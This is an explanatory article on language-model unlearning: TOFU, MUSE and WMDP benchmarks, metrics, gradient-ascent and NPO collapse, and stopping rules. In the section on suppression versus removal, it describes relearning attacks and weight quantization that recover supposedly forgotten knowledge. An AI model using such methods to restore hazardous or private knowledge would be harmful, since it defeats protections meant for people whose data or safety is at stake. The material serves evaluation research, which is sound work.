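# Early stopping and utility limits in language model unlearning, and how deep the resulting edits go

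## What is an unlearning run trying to achieve, and how is it scored?

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Interest in doing this to language models comes partly from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and authors and newspapers have sued developers over copyrighted text. Safety is another motive, since a developer may not want to release a model that can help someone build a weapon. Deleting a file from the training corpus does not change a model that has already been trained on it. What the model learned from the file is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and there is no reliable way to find which of them encode one person's biography.

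An unlearning run takes a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains examples whose influence the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its behavior should not change. The run changes the model's weights but not its architecture. The best-known methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), make the forget text less likely under the model.

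The standard goal of unlearning is a model that behaves like one trained from the start without the forget set. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the task as finding the output distribution closest to the retrained model's, among those a method can reach. Retraining is the ideal because the model is never trained on the forget set, so its weights cannot retain knowledge from that text, and its general performance, which the literature calls utility, develops normally.

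Retraining is also too expensive. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, note that training a language model costs millions of dollars, while one person's request concerns a tiny amount of text. Requests also keep arriving. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, note that one retraining run cannot serve two requests made 31 days apart, because the European regulation allows 30 days for each. These problems motivate approximate methods, whose cost should grow with the size of the forget set rather than the training corpus.

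Without the retrained model, though, there is nothing to compare the result with. Researchers get around this by fine-tuning a finished model, that is, training it briefly on a small dataset of facts absent from its earlier training. This takes little enough compute to do twice, once on all the new data and once on the retain set alone. The second model is the retain-only reference, and it stands in for full retraining. Maini and colleagues concede that this limits their benchmark to knowledge acquired in fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining, where the same fact may appear in many documents, could well be harder to remove.

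### The benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to invent the authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Because she is fictional, a model can only learn this from fine-tuning on TOFU. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data), and the retain set covers the rest. The benchmark dates from early 2024 and is still widely used; *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports TOFU scores next to those of a retrained model.

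MUSE uses real text, and much more of it. Its News part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which Llama 2 had not seen before Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. One question is about the new position of British MP Stuart McDonald, and the correct answer is treasurer of the Scottish National Party. In the Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set comes from a fan-written encyclopedia about them. A model must forget the novels but retain the encyclopedia, which is difficult because the two overlap so much.

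*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, targets hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and topics close to it, because publishing the material itself would be hazardous. *ICCU* (2026) explains that models pick up such knowledge in pretraining, so researchers apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model. WMDP therefore has no retain-only reference model, since building one would mean pretraining again on a filtered corpus. The natural baseline is instead the 25 percent expected from random guessing. But a model that had never seen the hazardous text might score somewhat higher from general science knowledge alone, so even here the lowest score is not obviously the right one.

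### The scores

ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. TOFU's version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the correct answer. Unlearning aims for a low score on the forget set and a high score on the retain set.

ROUGE-L measures word overlap rather than factual accuracy. If a model replies that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance, the fact is wrong, but the reply scores 0.8 because it contains eight of the ten words in the correct answer, in the same order. For the same reason, a model that knows nothing about the authors in TOFU still scores above zero. Maini and colleagues measured 0.36 for Llama-2-7B before it had seen any TOFU data, and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

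Lee and colleagues use ROUGE-L to compute two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The verbatim score is based on how the model continues a passage when given its opening, and the question score is based on its answers to questions about the text.

| MUSE score | Original model | Retain-only reference | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim, forget set | 58.4 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
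| News, questions, forget set | 63.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| News, questions, retain set | 55.2 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, verbatim, forget set | 99.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Books, questions, forget set | 59.4 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Books, questions, retain set | 66.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent has overshot, though it looks like a complete success if you read only the forget-set rows. It scores zero on every row, including the retain set, which means its output no longer resembles an answer at all. A model that never saw the articles still shares a fair number of words with the correct answers. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports something similar on TOFU, where the baseline methods fall well below the retrained model on forget-set ROUGE because their replies are mostly nonsense.

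Extraction strength handles the Romance problem better than ROUGE-L does. The evaluator gives the model a question and the first words of the correct answer, and looks for the shortest opening after which the model completes the rest exactly. The score is the share of the answer that the evaluator did not have to supply. It is 1 if the model produces the whole answer from the question alone and 0 if no opening helps, so a low score is good on the forget set. Suppose the model that said "Romance" adds "Fiction" once it is given every word through "Historical". The evaluator has supplied nine of the ten words, so extraction strength is 0.1, compared with 0.8 for ROUGE-L. (The real metric counts tokens, the word fragments that models process.) A retain-only reference should score low but not quite zero, because the end of a sentence is often guessable.

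In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared twelve forget metrics on models whose training they controlled and found extraction strength the most reliable overall. However, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) argues that because extraction strength requires an exact match, a model that reproduces nearly the whole answer but gets one word wrong near the end can score as low as a model that is wrong from the first word.

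Results from Dorna and colleagues also suggest that the ideal is far from total silence about the forget set. They combined extraction strength and three other forget metrics into a composite score, where higher means more forgetting. The retain-only reference scored 0.31, while GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 0.97.

TOFU's own headline score, forget quality, has the comparison with the reference built in. It starts from a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $p$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $w_1, \dots, w_5$ in the same style. The truth ratio for question $q$ is

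$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(p \mid q)^{1/|p|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A value near 0 means that the model strongly prefers the truth, and a value around 1 means that it has no preference. The ratios for all forget questions form one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the reference. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative curves and converts it into a p-value: the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

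That p-value is the forget quality. Higher is better, and the reference compared with itself scores 1. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, treats values above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. Maini and colleagues found a value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set for a model fine-tuned on all of TOFU.

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the distance between the models. By the formula that Maini and colleagues use, the curves must differ by about 0.30 at some point for the test to distinguish two models at the 0.05 level on the smallest task, which has 40 questions. On the largest task, which has 400 questions, a difference of about 0.10 is enough. This makes forget quality hard to compare across tasks. Maini and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that produces gibberish can pass the test, since it may give right and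 wrong answers similarly low probabilities and so match the reference model's distribution. They therefore interpret forget quality only alongside a second score.

The second score is model utility, TOFU's combined measure of performance outside the forget set, where higher is better. TOFU measures the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L, and a truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) on the retain set, on questions about real authors, and on questions about world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so one low number pulls it down sharply. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31. The retain-only reference scores about as well as the original model because it went through nearly the same training. Dorna and colleagues put it at 0.99 of the original on a measure that combines model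 utility with a check for fluent output.

Evaluations on WMDP usually also test the model on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to detect collateral damage. Higher MMLU scores are better, and the target is the model's own score before unlearning because there is no reference to compare against. A small drop may be legitimate, since some MMLU subjects, such as virology and computer security, are close to what the run should remove.

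### Suppression and removal

All of these scores come from querying the model as it stands, and a model can score well whether the knowledge has been suppressed or removed. Knowledge is suppressed if the model no longer outputs it but someone can still recover it from the weights, and removed if it is no easier to recover than from a model that never learned it.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example from TOFU about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author of several books. The prompt was a sentence that listed "Promise by the Seine" and broke off before the next title. The fine-tuned model correctly continued with "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, it continued with "Tensor Law", which is wrong, so the run looks like a success on this question. Hu and colleagues then briefly trained the unlearned model on other forget-set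 questions, none of which contained the missing title, and it again completed the prompt with "Le Petit Sultan". The title cannot have come from the new training, so it must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

In this procedure, called a relearning attack, the attacker trains the unlearned model a little on text related to the forget set, then tests it on forget examples left out of that training. The attacker needs either the model's weights or a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune it, but doesn't need the original model or the complete forget set. The training text must be kept separate from the test questions, because otherwise the model may be learning the answers afresh. Hu and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment for training the model on the first three Harry Potter novels and then testing it on some questions that those novels answer directly.

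The retain-only reference is also the control here. It was never trained on "Petit Sultan", so its score after the same brief training comes from guesswork and new learning. Removal means that the unlearned model scores no higher than the reference after that training.

A successful attack is strong evidence that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of removal, because an attacker who trains on the wrong text may recover nothing from a model that still holds all of the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that recovery depends heavily on whether the training text shares the forget set's sentence structure, and only a little on whether it shares the topic.

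Whether unlearning must remove knowledge or only suppress it depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Suppression alone seems reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but less so for weights that anyone can download and fine-tune.

Before release, a model usually has to have low forget scores, ideally at the level of the retain-only reference, and still be useful. Maini and colleagues plot forget quality on the vertical axis and model utility on the horizontal one, so a good run moves straight up from the original model toward the reference. The four baseline methods they tried moved up and to the left, losing utility as they gained forget quality. On the larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. These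 requirements don't include surviving a relearning attack. Dorna and colleagues include such an attack in their software, but they recommend stress tests of this kind for a final audit before deployment and not for routine use, because the tests require access to the weights and additional training.

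## Why can gradient ascent and NPO not simply run to the end?

Ordinary training has a natural end. For a prompt $x$ followed by a text $y$, it minimizes the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the text under a model with weights $\theta$. No probability exceeds 1, so the loss cannot fall below 0, and the updates shrink as it gets close. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimizes

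$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

the average over the forget set $D_f$. This loss has no minimum, because a probability can always move closer to 0, and its logarithm then keeps falling. Cutting the probability of an answer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion also lowers the loss by 2.3, although the model would practically never have produced the answer anyway.

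The updates don't shrink either. To choose the next token, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. If the next token of the forget text has probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$. Ordinary training shrinks this slope by driving $p$ toward 1, while ascent drives $p$ toward 0, where the slope is steepest. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on a token once the model has stopped producing it. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) derives from this that weights and gradients grow without bound. A model can also make the correct token less likely by raising the logits of other tokens, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, and nothing in the loss requires those tokens to make sense.

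### Catastrophic collapse

*Negative Preference Optimization* tracked Llama-2-7B-chat through ten epochs of gradient ascent on TOFU (an epoch is one pass over the forget set). Model utility fell quickly to zero. Forget quality rose very briefly and then fell too, and the answers degenerated into gibberish. The paper named this problem catastrophic collapse.

On the smallest task, which has two authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. On the tasks with 10 and 20 authors, it never reached the 0.05 threshold before it fell to a very small value. But the researchers scored these larger runs only once per epoch, so they could have missed a brief higher peak. At their batch size of 32, an epoch is about six steps on the 10-author task and twelve or thirteen on the 20-author task.

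Forget quality can fall as forgetting continues because it measures how closely the model matches the retain-only reference. The original model assigns true answers a higher probability, relative to false ones, than the reference does. Gradient ascent lowers this relative probability until it is near the reference's level, then continues past it.

Later experiments showed the same pattern. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that utility under plain gradient ascent collapses within tens of steps. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) applied a series of unlearning requests to Llama 3.1, each starting from the model produced by the previous one. With gradient ascent, the MMLU score fell from 0.58 after the first request to 0.31 after the fifth, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

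Taking smaller steps mostly postpones the collapse. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tried a lower learning rate with the ordinary ascent loss and got slower forgetting and poorer results. Practitioners therefore usually run ascent for only a few epochs, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes. It is hard to know beforehand when to stop because, according to *Negative Preference Optimization*, the right moment varies from task to task with no discernible pattern.

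### How NPO weakens the push

NPO adapts direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget text as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and let

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

be the log-ratio of the text's current probability to its original one. It is 0 at the start and becomes negative as the text becomes less likely. The NPO loss for one text is

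$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the practitioner sets. The derivative of this loss with respect to $r$ is $2e^{\beta r}/(1 + e^{\beta r})$, which equals $2\sigma(\beta r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Since $\pi_0$ never changes, the gradient of $r$ is the same as the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, and the chain rule gives

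$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{NPO}} = 2\sigma(\beta r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second factor is the gradient ascent update, so for each text NPO moves the model in the same direction as ascent but scales the update down more as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $2\sigma(\beta r)$ is 1 at $r = 0$, about 0.24 at $r = -20$ and about 0.013 at $r = -50$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor stays close to 1 over a wider range of $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

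The log-ratio covers the whole answer, so how much a value of −50 lowers each token's probability depends on the answer's length. Spread equally over 40 tokens, it leaves each token 29 percent as likely as before, compared with less than 1 percent over 10 tokens. NPO can therefore almost stop lowering the probability of a long answer while many of its words remain fairly probable.

The NPO loss approaches its lower bound of 0 as $r$ goes to minus infinity but never reaches it, so a run slows down without reaching a minimum. *BLADE* (2026) uses a forget loss that does reach its minimum. It trains the model to be uncertain about the next token of the forget text, and the loss and its gradient become exactly zero once the uncertainty reaches a set fraction of the maximum.

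*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also examines drawbacks of NPO's comparison with the original model. The factor is 1 for every text at the start, so early in the run NPO offers little more protection than gradient ascent. NPO also ignores how well the original model knew each text. It can make a barely remembered answer far less likely than necessary, while doing too little to suppress one the model knew by heart. Fan and colleagues found that their variant, which drops the original model from the formula, came closer to the retrained model on strongly memorized examples.

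### Linear and logarithmic divergence

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves how much difference the fading factor makes in logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model and sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of their features. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with no retain term, at least as many features as forget examples, and forget inputs that are nearly at right angles to each other, so that changing the output for one hardly affects the others.

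Suppose there are $n$ forget examples and the run takes $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Under gradient ascent, the total change in the model's raw outputs on those examples stays between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt{n}$, so it grows linearly with the number of steps. A smaller learning rate doesn't fix this, because halving $\eta$ only doubles the number of steps needed to produce the same change. Under NPO, the change grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1 + c\,\eta t/n)$ for some constant $c$, which is exponentially slower.

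A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose ascent lowers the log-probability of a text by one unit per step. NPO then lowers it by $2\sigma(\beta r)$ units per step, which is close to $2e^{\beta r}$ once $r$ is well below zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, every further unit takes about 10 percent more steps than the one before. Treating the steps as continuous gives these values:

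| Steps | Fall in log-probability, ascent | Fall in log-probability, NPO | NPO factor at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 0.001 |

Making the NPO run ten times longer eventually adds only about 23 units.

The theorem is about outputs on the forget examples, so it does not directly show that anything else breaks. But a language model uses the same weights for the forget text and everything else, so it is reasonable to expect that pushing the forget outputs further will damage the rest. The TOFU runs fit this expectation. NPO's forget quality rose to a plateau within several epochs, while gradient ascent's collapsed. The training schedule may explain part of the plateau, because the learning rate declined steadily after the first epoch, which would have flattened any curve near the end. But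 gradient ascent collapsed under the same schedule, so the loss function must account for much of the difference.

The experiments also used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. If the gradients shrink on all forget texts at once, this rescaling should partly compensate, so a real NPO run probably slows down less than the table suggests.

Gradient ascent produces usable checkpoints, which have forgotten something and still work, for perhaps a few steps. NPO extends this period to several epochs, but the factor that slows the damage slows the forgetting equally. At $r = -50$, that factor has reduced a forget text's effect on the update to about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start, whether or not the knowledge has gone from the weights.

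### What a retain term adds

Both methods usually run with a second loss that protects the retain set $D_r$. GradDiff minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Other versions replace the retain loss with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current and the original model's predictions on the retain set. This is a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, so it penalizes any change in the predictions, including a change in which wrong answers the model finds plausible.

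These terms do little at first. The original model already gives the retain answers high probability, so the retain loss has almost no gradient, and the KL divergence has none because the two models start out identical. Once ascent begins to damage the retain answers, the gradients of these terms grow and counteract the damage. This lets the model change more on the forget set before its performance on the retain set suffers.

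Gradient ascent can still outweigh the retain loss. Its objective is unbounded, and some changes to the weights make the forget text less likely while barely affecting the retain text, so the retain loss does little to oppose them. The retain set also covers only a sample of what the model can do, and abilities outside that sample have no direct protection.

*Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* reports that GradDiff kept Llama 3.1's MMLU score stable over successive unlearning requests, whereas plain gradient ascent had cut it by almost half by the fifth request. But GradDiff's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of ten, fell from 8.0 after the fourth request to 4.9 after the fifth and 4.5 after the tenth, a collapse that MMLU alone would not have revealed. NPO declined gradually over the same series.

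On TOFU's smallest task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step with or without the retain loss. *Negative Preference Optimization* also includes a synthetic experiment with 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points, small enough to follow for 2,000 steps. Ascent with a retain loss came very close to the retrained model on the forget points within 1,200 steps, but kept drifting away from it on the retain points. NPO with the same retain loss drifted slowly and then settled. *Stable Forgetting* also finds that weights grow excessively under GradDiff and identifies the ascent term as the main cause.

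A retain term works better with NPO than with gradient ascent because NPO's updates weaken as training continues. On the 20-author task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving model utility. Raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both scores, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers much like those of the retain-only reference model. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased utility further but lowered forget quality, because too strong a retain term interferes with forgetting. Yin and colleagues argue that as NPO's updates weaken, the retain term increasingly determines where the model settles.

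### When forget and retain data overlap

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that sometimes no checkpoint along the run is good, however well the stop is timed. Their main experiments use ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. Models this small take little compute to train, so for every setting they could compare 100 unlearned classifiers with 100 retrained without the forget set. They measured how strongly the classifiers favor the right class, and a score of 0 means that the two groups match.

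The experiments covered nine forget sets of 10 to 500 pictures and, for gradient ascent, 35 combinations of learning rate and number of epochs. Most runs either broke the classifier or left it nearly unchanged. When the pictures in the forget set had an especially large influence on the classifier's predictions, no run showed any sign of success. Alternating ascent with ordinary training on the retain set produced some good runs on another forget set, but they used about a quarter as much compute as retraining to forget 0.2 percent of the data.

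With ten random pictures, some plain gradient ascent runs seemed to work, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion. A large enough search over settings will turn up a few runs that happen to pass close to the target. Those runs need the right learning rate and the right stopping time, and the researchers could recognize them only by comparing them with the retrained classifiers.

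Their explanation is that the forget and retain data depend on each other. A classifier retrained without 500 random pictures has still learned from thousands of similar ones, so it should recognize the missing pictures about as well as any new picture. By their bound, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that its accuracy on the 500 differs from its expected accuracy on new pictures by ten percentage points or more. An unlearning method that makes the classifier fail on those pictures moves it away from the retrained one.

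Mavrothalassitis and colleagues extend the argument to logistic regression, with descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. In the extreme case, the forget examples are copies of the retain examples. Retraining without the copies changes nothing, but descent and ascent cancel exactly. Only the regularizer, a standard penalty that pulls weights toward zero, still has an effect, and the model loses everything it learned. The best checkpoint is therefore the one at step 0. They prove that in a range of less extreme cases, too, the method moves the model in the opposite direction from the retrained one, so early stopping only limits the harm. They also construct a small example in which further training on the retain set cannot repair the damage, because the model has settled into a different and worse solution.

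None of these experiments involves a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models. Their warning about choosing the best results in hindsight still applies to TOFU, where ascent has the same narrow and unpredictable window. The claim that ascent points the wrong way from the start applies less well to invented facts. Text about other authors does not reveal that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, so a retrained model would assign that answer a much lower probability. Ascent on an invented fact therefore starts in the right direction, and the brief rise in forget quality on TOFU is consistent with that.

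Ascent also penalizes the rest of the sentence, including "predominantly writes in the genre of", which is ordinary English to which the retain-only reference should not assign a low probability. On TOFU's 20-author task, Yin and colleagues found that about 44 percent of the two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Shared wording is a cruder notion than the statistical dependence in the proofs, but it suggests one way that forgetting a biography could damage the model's ability to write about anyone else. The argument is probably stronger for the Harry Potter task in MUSE, where a model retrained with only the encyclopedia could correctly answer many questions about the books it never saw.

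## Which rules decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep?

The simplest rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance and keep the final model, but it transfers poorly between models. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried standard methods, including gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO, for ten epochs at a single learning rate before opening a public unlearning competition. These settings caused too much forgetting in a model with 7 billion parameters and too little in one with 1 billion.

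Researchers usually save several checkpoints, often from runs with different settings, and choose among them afterwards, which requires storage and repeated evaluation. They can instead monitor a score during training and stop when it crosses a threshold. This saves computation, but they must settle on a checkpoint without seeing later ones. With either method, they have to decide what the chosen model should be best at.

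### Stopping at a forget threshold

Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, stop gradient ascent once the model reproduces the forget text no better than text it never saw. They use two scores. For a sequence $x$ of $T$ tokens, extraction likelihood is

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t}\big),$$

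where $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's own continuation of the tokens before position $t$. The overlap is the share of $n$-token runs in that continuation that also occur in the true remainder $x_{\geq t}$. With $n = 10$, the model scores only where it reproduces ten tokens in a row. Memorization accuracy is

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\big],$$

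the share of positions at which the model's top guess for the next token is correct, given the true text up to that point. A sequence counts as forgotten once neither score exceeds its average on text from outside the training data.

The threshold for memorization accuracy is well above zero because much ordinary English is predictable. It substitutes for a retain-only reference, which would require training another model, but it is measured on different text from the text being unlearned. A model retrained without a standard legal notice would still predict that notice much better than average text, so a run meant to unlearn it would continue past the right stopping point. With unusually unpredictable text, the run would stop too soon.

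This rule does not protect utility. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) used GradDiff to remove 32 sequences from GPT-Neo, a small model. They froze the model and trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to it. After 20 epochs the model had not forgotten enough. With more epochs or a higher learning rate it did, but its reasoning and dialogue scores dropped significantly. Stopping only at the forget threshold would therefore have meant keeping the damaged model.

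Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, build the threshold into the forget loss. Their method, MASC, goes through each forget text token by token and compares the logit $z(y_t)$ of the true next token with the logits of the $k$ most likely other tokens, the set $S_k$:

$$m_t = \beta z(y_t) - \log \sum_{v \in S_k} e^{\beta z(v)}.$$

When $\beta = 1$, this margin is the log-odds of the true token against its $k$ closest rivals combined. If the model could choose only among these $k+1$ tokens, the true token's probability would exceed a set level $\rho$ exactly when $m_t > \log(\rho/(1-\rho))$. A token above this threshold counts as still dominating its alternatives. The forget loss pushes down tokens above or just below the threshold and leaves the rest alone, while a KL term limits changes to the model's outputs on the retain set.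 At regular intervals, MASC takes 8 to 16 forget sequences from outside the current training batch and computes the share of tokens that still dominate. The run stops the first time this share is at most $\alpha$.

On TOFU, Di Gennaro and colleagues set $\rho = 0.7$, $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.475$. A run can therefore end while, for nearly half of the monitored tokens, the model gives the token more than 70 percent of the probability it divides between that token and its ten closest alternatives. The tolerance $\alpha$ is 0.55 on MUSE News and 0.10 on MUSE Books, so a new dataset would presumably need its own value.

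A high tolerance is defensible because ordinary wording should stay predictable, but the rule counts all tokens equally. If each word in the ten-word answer about Carmen Montenegro were one token, four could still dominate, possibly including "Historical" and "Fiction".

Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that the model reproduces an answer of $T$ tokens exactly with probability at most $\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$ (for $\beta = 1$) if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of those tokens no longer dominate. With the TOFU settings, this limit is about 0.0006 for a 40-token answer but 0.12 for a 10-token one. The stopping rule uses an average over several sequences, so individual answers may not meet the condition. The proof also covers only verbatim reproduction, and Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that it does not limit what the model reveals in other words.

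MASC's main advantage is speed. On TOFU's 20-author task, it took 88 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for six other methods run for their recommended number of epochs. These times exclude evaluating saved checkpoints, which only the other methods would need in practice. Some of the gain comes from training only an adapter, but MASC still took just 141 seconds when it updated all the weights. Its stopping point on TOFU was also fairly stable across random seeds, averaging step 80 with a standard deviation of 6.5.

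The stopping point depends on how the threshold is defined. Raising $k$ from 10 to 1,000 adds many weak rivals to the sum, which lowers the margin even if the model has not changed. With $k = 1,000$, the run ended at step 74 instead of step 82, and ROUGE-L on the forget set was 0.64 instead of 0.30. Model utility was almost the same in both runs, so the difference could not have been detected from utility.

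Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that the model matches the retain-only reference. MASC's forget quality on TOFU averaged 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is better than the other six methods but far below 0.05. The stopping rule also depends on MASC's own loss. Over the same amount of forget text, the share of dominant tokens fell steadily under MASC but barely moved under GradDiff or SimNPO, the variant of NPO by Fan and colleagues.

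Di Gennaro and colleagues tested, in an appendix, whether the forget text comes back when the weights are rounded to 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. This is an easier test than a relearning attack, which they did not run. On MUSE News, MASC's verbatim score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and its question score from 19.4 to 28.8, both still below the retain-only reference. MASC's scores on Books did not rise, while SimNPO's verbatim score there rose from 0 to 71. They ran these tests after training, so the results did not affect when MASC stopped.

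### Forgetting as much as possible above a utility floor

With a utility floor, the practitioner first decides how much general performance the model must keep, then looks for the most forgetting within that limit. In the SemEval competition, a 7-billion-parameter model had to score above 0.371 on MMLU, which was 75 percent of its accuracy before unlearning. The organizers wanted to exclude methods such as gradient ascent that score well on forgetting by wrecking the model. They set no floor for the smaller model because its MMLU accuracy was close to guessing from the start. They ran each team's code on private data under a time limit and ranked the best of up to five submissions.

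The final score was the average of a task score (for what the model had forgotten and retained), a privacy score, and MMLU accuracy. A team called SHA256 scored 0.711, slightly more than the official winner's 0.706, but the organizers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275, which was below the floor and barely better than guessing.

Above the floor, MMLU had little influence on the ranking. The original model scored about 0.495, so matching that score instead of just meeting the floor added only about 0.04 to the final average, while the other two components could each add up to 0.33. Even so, the top five teams scored well above the floor, with MMLU accuracies between 0.436 and 0.485.

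Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, set a much stricter utility floor. They search over settings for each method, keep only checkpoints with at least 95 percent of the original utility, and choose the one with the best unlearning score. On WMDP, this is the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions. On TOFU, it is the one with the highest forget quality, meaning the closest match to the retain-only reference rather than the most forgetting.

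Some methods can unlearn very little within a 5 percent loss of utility. On TOFU's 20-author task with Llama-2-7B, GradDiff raised the base-10 logarithm of forget quality from −16.9 to −13.8, but the 0.05 threshold is about −1.3 on that scale. On WMDP's biology questions, it lowered accuracy only from 64.7 to 58.0 percent.

Xiao and colleagues' method, ReGLU, achieved more forgetting under the same floor. It starts the adapter in directions along which the model's internal activations vary a lot on forget text and little on retain text, then penalizes changes that overlap with the main retain directions. Adding it to GradDiff brought biology accuracy down to 41.8 percent. On TOFU, ReGLU worked best with Cha and colleagues' bounded forget loss, which makes the most likely alternative token more probable than the forgotten one. Together they reached −1.1 on the 20-author task, enough to pass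 the threshold, but only −5.4 on the 10-author task. All of these runs trained adapters, so they don't show what training the full model could achieve under the same floor.

A utility floor can also be very loose. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) made two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, forget Elon Musk. For each method, they tried several learning rates and numbers of epochs, then kept the checkpoint that had forgotten the most among those with a utility perplexity below 100. Both models started at about 5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At 100, the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

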